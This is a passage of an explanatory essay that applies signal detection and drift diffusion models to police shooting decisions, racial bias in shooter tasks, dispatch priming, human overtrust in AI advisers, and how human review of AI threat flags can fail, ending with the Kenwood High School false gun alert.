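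The player sees up to four empty scenes, such as a park or a station, for a second or less each. Then a man appears in the last scene, holding either a gun or a harmless object (a drinks can, a camera, a phone or a wallet). The player has to press "shoot" for a gun and "don't shoot" for anything else. Half of the men are Black and half are white, and half of each group are armed, so a man's race gives no clue to what he is holding. Each answer wins or loses points:

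| | Player presses "shoot" | Player presses "don't shoot" |
|---|---|---|
| Armed man | +10 | −40 |
| Unarmed man | −20 | +5 |

A player who takes longer than a time limit, usually 850 milliseconds, also loses points. Shooting an unarmed man scores 25 points less than the right answer, and failing to shoot an armed one scores 50 less. By the cost rule, a player who wants the most points should shoot whenever the chance of a gun is above 25/(25 + 50), or one third, whatever the man's race.

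Shooting an armed man counts as a hit and shooting an unarmed one as a false alarm. Researchers calculate d′ from the two rates, once for Black men and once for white men. They also calculate the position of the threshold, written c:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

When c is 0, the threshold lies halfway between the average armed man and the average unarmed one. A negative c means the player shoots on weaker evidence.

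### Students, civilians and police officers

In the first experiment, 40 students had 850 milliseconds to answer and made mistakes in only 4% of trials. The bias showed mainly in their speed. They shot armed Black men about 10 milliseconds faster than armed white men, and took about 10 milliseconds longer to decide against shooting unarmed Black men than unarmed white men.

A second experiment cut the time limit to 630 milliseconds and paid students a cent per point. The 39 students in the analysis failed to shoot 12% of the armed white men but 7% of the armed Black men. They shot 12% of the unarmed white men and 16% of the unarmed Black men. For Black men, z(93%) is 1.48 and z(16%) is −0.99, so c is about −0.24. For white men, c is close to 0. The d′ is about 2.5 for both, so the students told guns from phones equally well for Black and white men.

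The likelihood ratio at the threshold is e^(c × d′), which is 0.55 for Black men and 1.08 for white men. Because half of the men were armed, the students were in effect shooting Black men when the chance of a gun was above 36%, and white men only when it was above 52%. Under the game's point system, the best threshold for both was one third, so the students lost more points through their reluctance to shoot white men. The bias is the gap between the students' two thresholds. A negative c is not in itself a fault in this game, because the best threshold is below 50%.

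Correll and colleagues left six confusing pictures out of their main analysis, including one of an unarmed Black man whom more than 90% of players shot. With those pictures included, the difference in mistaken shootings was no longer statistically significant, though the other results held.

Personal dislike of Black people does not seem to explain the bias. In a third experiment, with 45 students, the bias in speed was unrelated to their scores on prejudice questionnaires. It was larger in students who thought most white Americans see Black people as violent. In a fourth experiment, with adults from Denver, the 25 Black participants showed about as much bias as the 21 white participants.

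*Across the Thin Blue Line* (Correll, Park and colleagues, 2007) then compared police officers with civilians from the same city. The table shows these results alongside those of the first two student experiments.

| Players | Time limit (ms) | d′, Black men | d′, white men | c, Black men | c, white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 students | 850 | 3.30 | 3.28 | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| 39 students | 630 | 2.48 | 2.47 | −0.24 | 0.03 |
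| 127 Denver civilians | 850 | 3.12 | 3.24 | −0.09 | −0.03 |
| 124 Denver officers | 850 | 3.54 | 3.50 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| 113 officers from 14 states | 850 | 3.42 | 3.43 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 45 Denver civilians | 630 | 1.39 | 1.47 | −0.30 | −0.19 |
| 31 Denver officers | 630 | 2.39 | 2.17 | −0.07 | −0.12 |

The civilians set a lower threshold for shooting Black men than white men at both time limits. The officers did not clearly do this at either limit, although the difference for the Denver officers at 850 milliseconds was close to statistically significant. But the officers were as biased as the civilians in reaction time. In the test with the longer time limit, all three samples were 8 to 12 milliseconds faster to shoot armed Black men than armed white men, and 13 to 16 milliseconds slower to decide not to shoot unarmed Black men than unarmed white men.

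The officers' clearest advantage was in discriminability, the ability to tell armed men from unarmed men. Based on the averages in the table, civilians with 630 milliseconds to answer shot roughly 35% of unarmed Black men and 29% of unarmed white men, while officers shot roughly 13% and 17%. The evidence that officers are also less biased in their thresholds is weaker. The overall test for a difference between the three samples found none at 850 milliseconds and fell just short of significance at 630 milliseconds.

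Practice had a similar effect on students. When 58 of them played the game twice in one day, the difference in thresholds disappeared in the second game, while the difference in reaction times stayed the same. Two days later the difference in thresholds was back, and it disappeared again in that day's second game. The effect of fifteen minutes of practice evidently does not last two days, but police training is much longer.

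Later studies have mostly found the same bias. Pacific Standard's *Many Are Quicker to Shoot If the Target Is Black* describes the psychologists Yara Mekawi and Konrad Bresin's meta-analysis of 42 studies. Players were quicker to shoot armed Black targets, slower to spare unarmed ones, and had a lower threshold for shooting Black targets. They mistakenly shot more unarmed Black targets in states with permissive gun laws, although those states also differ in many other ways. *The World Is Not Black and White*, by Sadler, Correll and colleagues, used targets from several ethnic groups and found the bias in speed among both students and police officers. *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups* tested officers and civilians with Arab and white targets, and found that players shot armed Arab men faster and missed fewer of them.

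Findings on discriminability, or how well people tell guns from other objects, are less consistent. In the 2007 comparison, civilians with 850 milliseconds to answer did slightly but significantly worse when the man was Black. *Pulling away from the trigger* (Burd, Burrow and Guyll, 2024) cites an earlier experiment by Greenwald and colleagues with the same result. In the study by Burd and colleagues, people who first wrote about their values or their purpose in life shot fewer unarmed targets and were no slower to respond.

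### How evidence builds up

Signal detection theory treats each decision as a single look at the evidence, so it cannot explain why a bias appears in reaction times with one time limit and in errors with another. In *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson (2017) used the drift diffusion model, which covers both reaction times and errors. In this model, the player takes in evidence from moment to moment, and a running total moves up towards a "shoot" boundary or down towards a "don't shoot" boundary. The evidence is noisy, so the total wanders until it reaches one of the boundaries and the player acts.

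Four quantities describe the process. The drift rate, δ, is the average strength of the evidence per unit of time, positive for guns and negative for other objects. The separation, α, is the distance between the two boundaries, and a cautious player sets them further apart. The starting point, β, is where the total begins, as a fraction of the way from the lower boundary to the upper one. The fourth is the time taken by everything else, such as moving a finger. With the noise scaled to 1, the chance of shooting is

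(1 − e^(−2δβα)) / (1 − e^(−2δα)).

Race could affect this process in two main ways. A player might start closer to "shoot" on seeing a Black man, which is what people usually mean by "trigger-happy". Or the player might weigh the evidence differently, treating a gun in a Black man's hand as stronger evidence for shooting and a phone in his hand as weaker evidence against it.

Error rates alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Suppose δ × α is 2 for guns and −2 for other objects, and the player starts halfway between the two decision thresholds.

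| | Unarmed men shot | Armed men missed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point halfway (β = 0.5) | 12% | 12% |
| Starting point moved to β = 0.57 | 16% | 9% |
| Evidence 19% weaker for harmless objects and 18% stronger for guns | 16% | 9% |

Both changes roughly reproduce how the students responded to Black men in 2002, but they differ in how quickly the mistakes occur. A player who starts too close to "shoot" makes the extra mistakes mostly in the fastest responses, because a little noise is enough to reach the boundary, whereas weaker evidence produces mistakes at every speed.

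Pleskac and colleagues fitted the model to four sets of results from 318 white students. According to Harman and colleagues' summary, the target's race changed how evidence built up but not the starting point. Some students also set their boundaries further apart for Black men, so they needed more evidence before deciding either way. Because of that caution, an ordinary count of errors could miss part of the bias.

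The model also explains the effect of the time limit. Players in a hurry set the boundaries closer together, so the biased evidence produces more wrong answers. With more time, they usually reach the right answer, and the bias appears as a delay. Officers who show bias only in their reaction times may therefore be taking in the same biased evidence as civilians but waiting for more of it.

A test with blurred pictures exposed another weakness of the older method, signal detection analysis. Blurring makes objects harder to recognise, so it should lower d′, but the analysis attributed the effect to the threshold. The "lower threshold" for Black men in the earlier experiments may therefore have been a difference in the evidence instead. If so, telling players to be more careful would reduce mistaken shootings but leave the bias in place.

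In *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot*, Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac applied the same model to police officers. Harman and colleagues report that the civilians in that work showed the biased build-up of evidence but the trained officers did not, and that the kind of information given in a dispatch call removed the bias.

### Officers in realistic simulators

Pressing a button in response to a photograph is very different from facing a moving, talking suspect. In *Modeling Police Officers' Deadly Force Decisions in an Immersive Shooting Simulator*, Pleskac, Cesario and colleagues had 659 Milwaukee officers use a realistic handgun to respond to life-like videos. The eight scenarios included traffic stops, a shoplifter and a domestic dispute. In each, the suspect was either cooperative or antagonistic, and at the end pulled out either a gun or a harmless object.

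Officers mistakenly shot unarmed Black suspects more often than unarmed white ones, but only when the suspect was cooperative. When they fired at an unarmed, cooperative suspect, they fired about 2.4 shots at Black suspects and 1.6 at white ones. The type of scenario and the suspect's behaviour affected decisions more than race did, by changing how ready officers were to shoot before they could see the object. Race affected the evidence only once officers could see the object, as it had with the students.

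Pleskac and colleagues found that race mattered only for cooperative suspects, which they had not expected. When they simulated 100 repeats of the experiment from their own estimates, 81 gave the same result. But a repeat with the same videos would also repeat any peculiarity of the actors, and only one actor played each combination of scenario, race and behaviour. If one Black actor pulled out his wallet more abruptly than his white counterpart, the difference could look like an effect of race. The researchers acknowledge that such differences may explain part of the result.

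James, James and Vila (2016) had reported the opposite in *The Reverse Racism Effect*. Between August 2012 and November 2013, they tested 80 patrol officers from Spokane, Washington, 76 of them white, in a similar simulator.

| | Black suspects | White suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to shoot an armed suspect | 1.32 seconds | 1.09 seconds |
| Scenarios with an unarmed suspect | 274 | 387 |
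| Of these, scenarios in which the officer fired | 2 (1%) | 54 (14%) |

Participants were slower to shoot armed suspects and shot fewer unarmed ones when the suspects were Black. Both results suggest a stricter threshold for shooting Black suspects. James and colleagues reported a difference of a little over threefold in mistaken shootings, but the odds ratio calculated from their counts is about 22. The natural logarithm of 22 is 3.1, so they may have reported the logarithm by mistake.

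The officers also took the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair faces with objects. It showed that 96% of them associated Black faces with weapons, but their scores did not predict whom they shot in the simulator.

James and colleagues consider three explanations. The Black suspects in the videos may have looked less threatening than the white ones, but they think this is unlikely because they matched the scenarios closely. The officers may have wanted to appear unbiased, although nobody had told them that race was being studied, and the differences in reaction time were too short for deliberate thought. James and colleagues prefer a third explanation, that officers fear the social and legal consequences of shooting a Black person. That fear makes a false alarm worse for the officer, so under the cost rule the threshold should rise.

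Fear of consequences is a plausible explanation, and one earlier study of police records found that officers fired more shots at white suspects. But James and colleagues dismiss the videos as an explanation too quickly. Each officer met at most five unarmed Black suspects and seven unarmed white ones, so one misleading video could have produced many of the 54 mistakes, much as a single photograph fooled nine in ten students in 2002. Such effects can be large. In the Milwaukee data, a statistical model that allowed for differences between videos predicted officers' errors far better than one that did not. In the group's earlier simulator experiments, civilians were also slower to shoot Black suspects, though they have less reason than police officers to fear for their careers.

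The Milwaukee study tested eight times as many officers, but neither study used enough actors to settle how officers in general treat Black and white suspects. Researchers could run a better test by filming dozens of actors of each race making the same movements, then having officers who don't know its purpose rate how threatening the movements look.

### When guns become rarer

By the cost rule, players should demand more evidence when fewer of the men are armed. For a player with a d′ of 2.5 and the usual points, the best thresholds would be:

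| Share of men armed | Best c | Unarmed men shot | Armed men missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | −0.72 | 30% | 2% |
| 50% | −0.28 | 17% | 6% |
| 25% | 0.16 | 8% | 14% |
| 1% | 1.56 | 0.25% | 62% |

In a master's thesis, *The Impact of Gun Prevalence and Background Race on Racial Bias*, D'Addario (2018) tested whether people adjust in this way. Earlier researchers had armed half the targets, but D'Addario had 112 students play the simulation with 25%, 50% or 75% of the targets armed. The students generally shot fewer unarmed men when guns were rarer, as the rule requires. But the racial bias generally grew, with faster shots at armed Black men and fewer misses. One possible reason is that the students raised their thresholds less for Black men, as if guns had become rarer mainly among white men.

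People who search luggage for banned items adjust in the same direction. D'Addario cites experiments in which banned items appeared in 50%, 10% or 1% of bags. As the items became rarer, searchers raised fewer false alarms but missed a larger share of the items. Other studies found up to five times as many misses at 10% as at 50%. Some of these extra misses would occur even if searchers followed the cost rule exactly, although researchers usually treat them as a failure. In the last row of the table, the player with the best possible score misses 62% of armed men. If a miss means a bomb on an aircraft, it is far more than twice as bad as a false alarm, and the searcher should not let the threshold rise so far.

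Players also learn base rates for separate groups. When researchers armed more of the Black targets than the white ones, the bias against Black targets grew, even among police officers. Suppose 60% of the Black men and 40% of the white men in the game are armed. To maximize points, a player should shoot a Black man once the likelihood ratio reaches 0.33 and a white man once it reaches 0.75, so bias raises the player's score. But players could also get their sense of the base rate from outside the game. In an experiment by Sim, Correll and Sadler, people who first read newspaper articles about Black criminals showed a pronounced bias, and people who read about white criminals showed none, though the articles contained no information about how many men in the game had guns.

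Harman and colleagues review experiments in which people give a rare outcome too much weight when they read its probability, but too little when they learn it by making the same choice repeatedly. They expect officers with years of peaceful encounters to overreact less than new recruits. Training may counteract this experience, because officers who practise mainly on scenarios that end in gunfire learn a base rate far above the real one. Harman and colleagues recommend including more scenarios that end peacefully.

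### What trained officers look at

*Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* (Li and Cui, 2026) reviews 15 studies that tracked the eyes of officers, recruits and students as they decided whether to use force. Good decisions depended on looking at the cues that reveal a threat, above all the suspect's hands and what they hold. Some mistakes came from "shooting before seeing", when an officer expected a gun and fired before identifying the object. In the evidence-accumulation model, such an officer starts very close to the "shoot" boundary. One officer in the Spokane study fired a hundredth of a second before the suspect drew a weapon.

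Officers with tactical training searched a scene more efficiently under stress, but years of service alone made less difference. Training in where to look made experienced officers faster but had little effect on how often they were right. They may have used the better evidence to decide sooner rather than more accurately. If so, trainers could ask them to use the time they save to look again.

Many of these studies were very small. One compared 11 elite officers with 13 novices, and another tested seven people. Comparisons between experts and novices also can't show that training caused the difference, because tactical units may select people who already search well.

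### From the simulator to the street

In the shooter task, half of the men are armed, a base rate that patrol officers almost never encounter. With that base rate, the students' 93% hit rate and 16% false-alarm rate for Black men mean that 85% of the Black men they shot had a gun. If only one man in a hundred were armed, the same hit and false-alarm rates would mean that only one in 18 of the Black men they shot had a gun. Officers on patrol presumably set a far stricter threshold, so error rates from the task are a poor guide to how often they would shoot unarmed people.

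The game also counts everyone with a gun as a lawful target. James and colleagues point out that American police may shoot only to stop an immediate threat of death or serious injury, so an officer who shot every armed person and no one else would score perfectly in the game but break the law.

Players must also choose one of two buttons before time runs out. An officer can hold fire by doing nothing, and can sometimes step behind a car, give another order or wait for help. These alternatives are like referring a doubtful case to a reviewer, which can do less harm than deciding at once. A player who makes a mistake loses points or a few cents, while an officer may kill someone or be killed. Anxiety can also move a threshold. Correll has conceded that the button-pressing task is "a poor simulation of the phenomenon". Realistic simulators remove some of these differences, but the officers using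 them still know that nobody will die.

Field records do not show which laboratory result is closer to the truth. Correll and colleagues cite US Justice Department data in which police killed Black suspects at about five times the rate of white suspects, relative to population. That ratio also reflects how often, and in what circumstances, officers confront people in each group. A study of police shootings in Philadelphia found that officers who shot unarmed people were more likely to have mistaken an object or a movement for a threat when the person was Black.

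Records of police shootings leave out the people officers could have fired at but didn't, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate for Black or white suspects from them. In a 1978 study by Fyfe, which James and colleagues cite, 60% of the Black suspects whom police shot were carrying handguns, compared with 35% of the white suspects. That might suggest that officers demanded stronger evidence before shooting Black suspects, but these percentages are precision figures, which depend on the base rate as well as the threshold. The students tested in 2002 had a lower threshold for Black men, yet their error rates would produce the same 60% and 35% if about 21% of the Black suspects and 7% of the white suspects had been armed.

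## How an alert changes the judgment of the person who receives it

Most operators have a person check each flag before anyone acts on it. In the invented population, a threshold of 2.27 produces about 11,700 false flags and 7.7 true ones, so about one flag in 1,500 is correct. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the flagged people who are dangerous and 10% of those who are harmless. If they judge independently of the classifier, a confirmation multiplies the odds of danger by its likelihood ratio, 9. They confirm about 1,170 harmless people and 6.9 dangerous ones, so about one confirmed flag in 170 is correct.

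### Reviewers who lean on the flag

The factor of 9 holds only if reviewers reach the verdict they would have reached without the flag. Suppose instead that they accept a share s of the flags without properly reviewing them and judge the rest independently. Their hit rate is then s + 0.9(1 − s), and their false-alarm rate is s + 0.1(1 − s).

| Flags accepted without a proper look | Harmless people confirmed | Dangerous people confirmed, of ten | Factor by which review multiplies the odds | Confirmed flags that are right |
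|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,170 | 6.9 | 9 | 1 in 170 |
| 10% | 2,200 | 7.0 | 4.8 | 1 in 320 |
| 25% | 3,800 | 7.1 | 2.8 | 1 in 530 |
| 50% | 6,400 | 7.3 | 1.7 | 1 in 880 |
| All | 11,700 | 7.7 | 1 | 1 in 1,500 |

A reviewer who confirms one flag in ten without checking it loses nearly half of the factor. Almost every flag is false, so almost everyone whose flag is confirmed this way is harmless.

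Reviewers can also examine every case properly but demand less evidence because of the flag. Reviewers who confirm 90% of dangerous people and 10% of harmless ones have a d′, a measure of how well they distinguish the two groups, of about 2.6. If the flag lowers their threshold until they confirm 97% of dangerous people, they also confirm about 25% of harmless ones. A confirmation then multiplies the odds that a person is dangerous by about 3.9 instead of 9.

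Reviewers should give the flag some weight, because a flagged person is about 66 times as likely to be dangerous as someone picked at random. But the chance that a flagged person is dangerous is still only one in 1,500. A reviewer who doesn't know this figure may start with a far higher estimate. Some reviewers also count the flag twice, first by reading the file more suspiciously and then by treating the flag as a further reason for concern.

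### Officers who expect a gun

Paul Taylor, a criminologist and former police officer, measured how much a single message can change someone's judgment. For *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2019), 306 serving officers took turns using a laser pistol in a simulator. Police1's *How ‘dispatch priming’ can drive some disastrous shooting decisions* describes the set-up. Every officer heard a dispatcher report a possible trespasser, a man peering into the windows of a house. About 100 officers heard nothing more. The others heard an update, chosen at random, that the man appeared to be holding a gun or that he appeared to be talking on a phone. The man then appeared on the simulator's screen with a hand in his jacket pocket. After a few seconds, he quickly pulled out either a phone or a gun and pointed it at the officer.

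| Update from the dispatcher | Officers who shot the man when he drew a phone |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| He appears to be holding a gun | 62% |
| He appears to be talking on a phone | 6% |

If about 50 officers in each group saw the phone, the 95% intervals for the false-alarm rate are 16% to 42% with neither message, 47% to 75% with the gun message and 1% to 17% with the phone message, so chance is a poor explanation for the differences. On the normal curve, the gun message raised the false-alarm rate by 0.9 standard deviations and the phone message lowered it by 1.0. If both messages changed only the threshold, they shifted it about equally far in opposite directions.

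Every officer who faced the gun fired, whatever the dispatcher had said. But Taylor noticed that officers who had been told about a phone fired much later when the man drew a gun, a delay that could get an officer killed on the street.

Taylor attributes the mistakes to confirmation bias, the habit of clinging to a first interpretation and overlooking evidence against it. Using a model where evidence builds up over time, Johnson and colleagues had described two ways such a message might work. It could move the officer's starting point closer to "shoot" before the man appears, or it could make the same movement, such as reaching for a wallet, look more threatening. Taylor's percentages fit either account. The question matters in practice because officers often have such information. In 55% of the police shootings in a Guardian database, dispatchers had told officers whether the person was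 armed. Callers sometimes falsely report a weapon to make the police come faster.

Officers can still have good reason to use these messages. Suppose dispatchers sent an update about every unarmed man and wrongly mentioned a gun in a share r of those calls. At the simulator's rates, officers would shoot 62% × r + 6% × (1 − r) of the men. This is below the 28% shot without an update if r is less than 39%. According to *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), a release from Taylor's university, officers seemed to be trying to avoid mistakes rather than always favouring their own safety.

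An AI gun detector makes this trade much worse. Staff call the police only when they think the camera has found a gun, so officers sent to an unarmed person have always heard the wrong message, and r is 100%. The 62% comes from a staged encounter in which a man thrust an object at the officer, so it is not an estimate of how often police would shoot after a false alert in real life. But a false alert would probably still make them more likely to shoot.

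In Forensic Magazine's *Incorrect Dispatch Information Linked to Deadly Force*, Taylor recommends that officers slow down where they can and watch the person from a safer position before approaching. He does not want dispatchers to withhold reports of weapons.

### A tenth of a second

Taylor then looked for a way to protect officers against a wrong message. In *“Engineering Resilience” Into Split-Second Shoot/No Shoot Decisions* (2021), Taylor tested 313 officers on nearly the same scene, and this time all of them heard that the man appeared to be holding a gun. Taylor randomly assigned each officer to start with the pistol aimed at the man, held at chest height, or held at navel height (Remsberg, *Study*).

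KUNM, a New Mexico radio station, reports that 64% of the officers who were already aiming shot the man with the phone, compared with over 50% of those who held the pistol at chest height and 30% of those who held it at navel height. Again, every officer who faced a gun fired, after an average of 0.51 seconds from the aimed position and 0.62 seconds from navel height.

The 30% is close to the 28% for officers in the first experiment who had heard nothing about a weapon. Taylor concludes that the lower position cancels the effect of the message. This is plausible, but the two figures come from different officers in different experiments.

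An officer's raised arms and pistol can hide the man's hands, and lifting the pistol from the navel gives the officer slightly longer to see the object. If either explanation is right, the lower position gives the officer better evidence, which improves discriminability rather than only shifting the threshold. A delay of 0.11 seconds could still matter in a real gunfight, and Taylor advises police departments not to restrict officers' options until there is more research.

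According to figures Taylor cites, officers wrongly perceived a threat in 14% of police shootings in Los Angeles from 2013 to 2017 and in about 10% of those in Philadelphia from 2007 to 2013.

### A robot that gives random advice

Officers have good reason to think a dispatcher is relaying what a witness saw. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people would also defer to a machine whose advice contained no information.

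In the first experiment, 135 students controlled a simulated armed drone. For each of 12 targets, they saw eight aerial pictures, each shown for 650 milliseconds and marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. The students said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were, and a humanlike robot agreed or disagreed at random. The students then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. A second experiment repeated the task online with 423 adults.

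| | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot disagreed with them, the online participants' final answers were right less than half the time. A random adviser is right half the time overall, but when it contradicts someone who is right 65% of the time, it is wrong 65% of the time. Accuracy fell less across all trials, because the robot's agreement had almost no effect. The students' overall accuracy fell from 72% to about 63%.

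Changing an answer could be reasonable, given what participants believed. When two independent opinions conflict, a person should follow the one more likely to be right. The robot had said that it could process such pictures but could make mistakes. In the second experiment, participants rated its ability at this task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. They had no feedback that might have corrected this belief. Students who kept their first answer had been 66% confident in it on average, while those who changed it had been 49% confident. Their error was mainly that they overestimated the robot's ability. A reviewer likewise needs to know how accurate a classifier is.

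Agreement had a less visible effect. When the robot agreed with participants, their confidence rose by 16 points, even though its agreement was random and so no evidence that they were right. A reviewer who confirms a false flag may likewise feel more confident than either the flag or their own judgment warrants, and convey that confidence to the police.

The robot's appearance made little difference. Students deferred about equally to a robot in the room and to its projection on a screen, and online participants changed 65% of their answers in response to a machine that replied only in a text box. Neither experiment included a human adviser, so we can't tell whether people trust a machine more than they would a colleague. Participants were less willing to change the answer "civilian" than the answer "enemy", which suggests some resistance to advice to kill.

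### Soldiers in training and the general public

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide within seven or ten seconds whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After most answers, participants received a suggestion attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the suggestion was right.

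People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after a suggestion from the AI. The chance peaked at 25% with a moderate background and fell to 16% with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to a little knowledge making people overconfident. The differences are small, though, and a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because the suggestion may have been right. These rates also include cases where the AI agreed with the participant, so they can't be compared directly with the 58% in the drone experiment.

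More skilled participants also changed fewer answers after AI advice. Those who got all five practice aircraft right changed 18% of their answers, while those who got none right changed more than 25%. A tested human analyst influenced participants more than a tested AI did, but when the advisers were still in testing, the AI had more influence.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

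| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Right in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer, adviser well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of easier trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right AI advice, share of easier trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets changed their answers less often than the civilians did, and paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Paying attention to testing would be a good habit in real work, but it could not help in the experiment because the tested adviser was right no more often than the untested one. Elsewhere the paper gives higher overall rates of changed answers, 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, with a similar gap between the groups.

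The rates of following wrong advice look low partly because they are calculated over all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues analysed only the trials with wrong advice and adjusted for other differences, they estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were equally averse to good advice, but this is uncertain. Judging by the number of trials, the 44% and 45% seem to include people who had already given the right answer and kept it. Cadets were right more often in practice, so more of them probably had nothing to correct. Cadets may therefore have been more willing to accept a correction, despite the similar totals.

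Military education may explain why the cadets followed wrong advice less often, but the groups differed in other ways. The civilians came from nine countries and took part in 2022, before chatbots became common, while the cadets took part in 2025. The civilians also scored only 52% in practice, barely better than guessing, so many of them had little reason to trust their own answers.

### Advice from an AI with the wrong base rate

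An adviser can also mislead people about how common something is. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people in Britain to decide from a list of symptoms whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants read that colds were the most common and that dengue was very rare in Europe. They saw 60 patients with each of two AIs. For each patient, they answered, saw the AI's diagnosis and answered again.

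The researchers had trained one AI on equal numbers of cases of the three diseases and the other mostly on dengue, so the second suggested dengue far too often. They then picked the patients so that each AI was right exactly half the time.

| | AI trained on balanced data | AI trained mostly on dengue |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected after right advice | 55% | 12% |
| Right answers abandoned after wrong advice | 42% | 25% |

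Participants seem to have noticed that something was wrong with the second AI, and they mostly ignored its advice. This protected many of their right answers, but they also rejected nearly all of its useful corrections. When they did defer to it, they gave up right answers about twice as readily as wrong ones.

The AI still influenced the participants. The researchers estimated from a statistical model that participants chose dengue for about 25% of patients before seeing any advice. After advice, the share was about 34% with the dengue-heavy AI and 22% with the balanced one. As the trials went on, participants using the dengue-heavy AI also chose dengue more often before they saw its advice. They seem to have discounted the AI's individual diagnoses but let the frequency of its dengue diagnoses influence how common they thought dengue was.

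Von Felten and colleagues say that participants showed little base-rate neglect for dengue at first, because they chose it less often than a cold. But participants still chose dengue 25% of the time, a very large share for a disease with six locally acquired cases in Europe. However, dengue was common among the patients they saw, so anyone who relied on the stated base rate would often have been wrong.

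The study was small and used members of the public, but a similar effect could occur in threat detection. A classifier trained on data in which half the people are dangerous will raise too many flags if nobody corrects its probabilities. Reviewers who see those flags all day may come to think danger is common, even if they doubt many of them.

### When reviewers stop listening

People who see a long run of false alarms may stop responding to true ones as well, a problem called alarm fatigue. In the invented population, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each flag encounters a dangerous person about once every 127 hours, which is more than three working weeks. A reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 99.9% of the time.

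Skipping flags would be a serious mistake. If a miss counts as a loss of 10,000 units and a review as a loss of 0.01, skipping a flag saves 0.01 units and loses about 6 on average. But reviewers notice the effort wasted on false alarms every day and may never hear about a person they missed.

Alarm fatigue is harder to detect than excessive trust. Suppose reviewers properly examine only half of the flags, chosen without regard to who is dangerous, and dismiss the rest. Their hit rate and false-alarm rate both halve, so the likelihood ratio is still 9 and one confirmed flag in 170 is still right. But they confirm only 3.5 of the ten dangerous people instead of 6.9. If they examine a tenth of the flags, they confirm 0.7. An operator who tracks only the precision of confirmed flags will see no change from alarm fatigue, while excessive trust lowers that precision.

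The two failures can also occur together. A tired reviewer might dismiss routine flags unread and accept any with a very high score.

Operators can check for alarm fatigue by adding known dangerous cases to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. The cases have to look like ordinary flags, or reviewers will learn to recognise the test.

To reduce excessive trust, Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for themselves before they see the AI's advice. But participants in their experiments had already given their own answer, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. The main benefit of recording a first answer may be that the operator can measure how accurate reviewers are alone and how much the AI influences their answers.

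Reviewers who receive only flagged cases know what the classifier concluded about each one. The operator could hide this by mixing in people whom the classifier did not flag. If those made up half of the queue, the reviewers' work would double, but the extra cases would also help the operator estimate how many dangerous people the classifier misses.

### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

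An AI camera system mistook student Taki Allen's bag of crisps for a gun while he was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County. The software, made by Omnilert, searches pictures from about 7,000 school cameras for objects that look like guns. According to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, the company's staff review alerts that reach a set threshold before school security staff receive them. That evening, Omnilert's staff judged that the picture showed a gun. A company spokesman told The Baltimore Banner that it still looked like one to most people. Allen, who says the police showed him the picture, said it looked like a bag of crisps.

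The Baltimore Banner published the school system's timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | School safety staff review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | Police arrive after a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

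Human reviewers caught the mistake within two minutes, but the police came anyway. The system had also sent the alert to school staff, and a school spokeswoman initially said the principal did not know the security office had cleared it. WMAR, a local television station, published a letter to parents in which the principal confirmed that the security department had cancelled the alert and that she had contacted the officer.

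A second reviewer adds protection only if the police wait for both to agree. In Baltimore County, someone who had not heard that the alert was cancelled could still set off a police response. The table shows how much requiring agreement matters if each recipient judges independently, with the invented reviewers' 90% hit rate and 10% false-alarm rate.

| When the police come | Real guns reported | False alerts reported | Likelihood ratio |
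|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two recipients believe the alert | 81% | 1% | 81 |
| The only recipient believes it | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| Either of two recipients believes it | 99% | 19% | 5.2 |
| Any of five recipients believes it | Nearly 100% | 41% | 2.4 |

People looking at the same misleading picture will not judge it independently, so real differences would be smaller. But sending alerts to more people "for awareness", as the school system put it, can make a false police call more likely if each can act alone.

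The alert also lost information before it reached the police. The security staff had a picture they could examine and reject. By the time the police set out, the alert had become a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, similar to the message that more than doubled mistaken shootings in Taylor's simulator. The officers drew their guns, but nobody fired.

Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same software but sends alerts only to its security team. Its head of school security, Jason Stoddard, told The Baltimore Banner that the system had produced no false positives in the district. He also described contacting parents after the system flagged children playing with toy weapons, so he may not count a toy gun as a false positive. In those cases, the security team could send the principal a picture and ask who the child was before anyone called the police.

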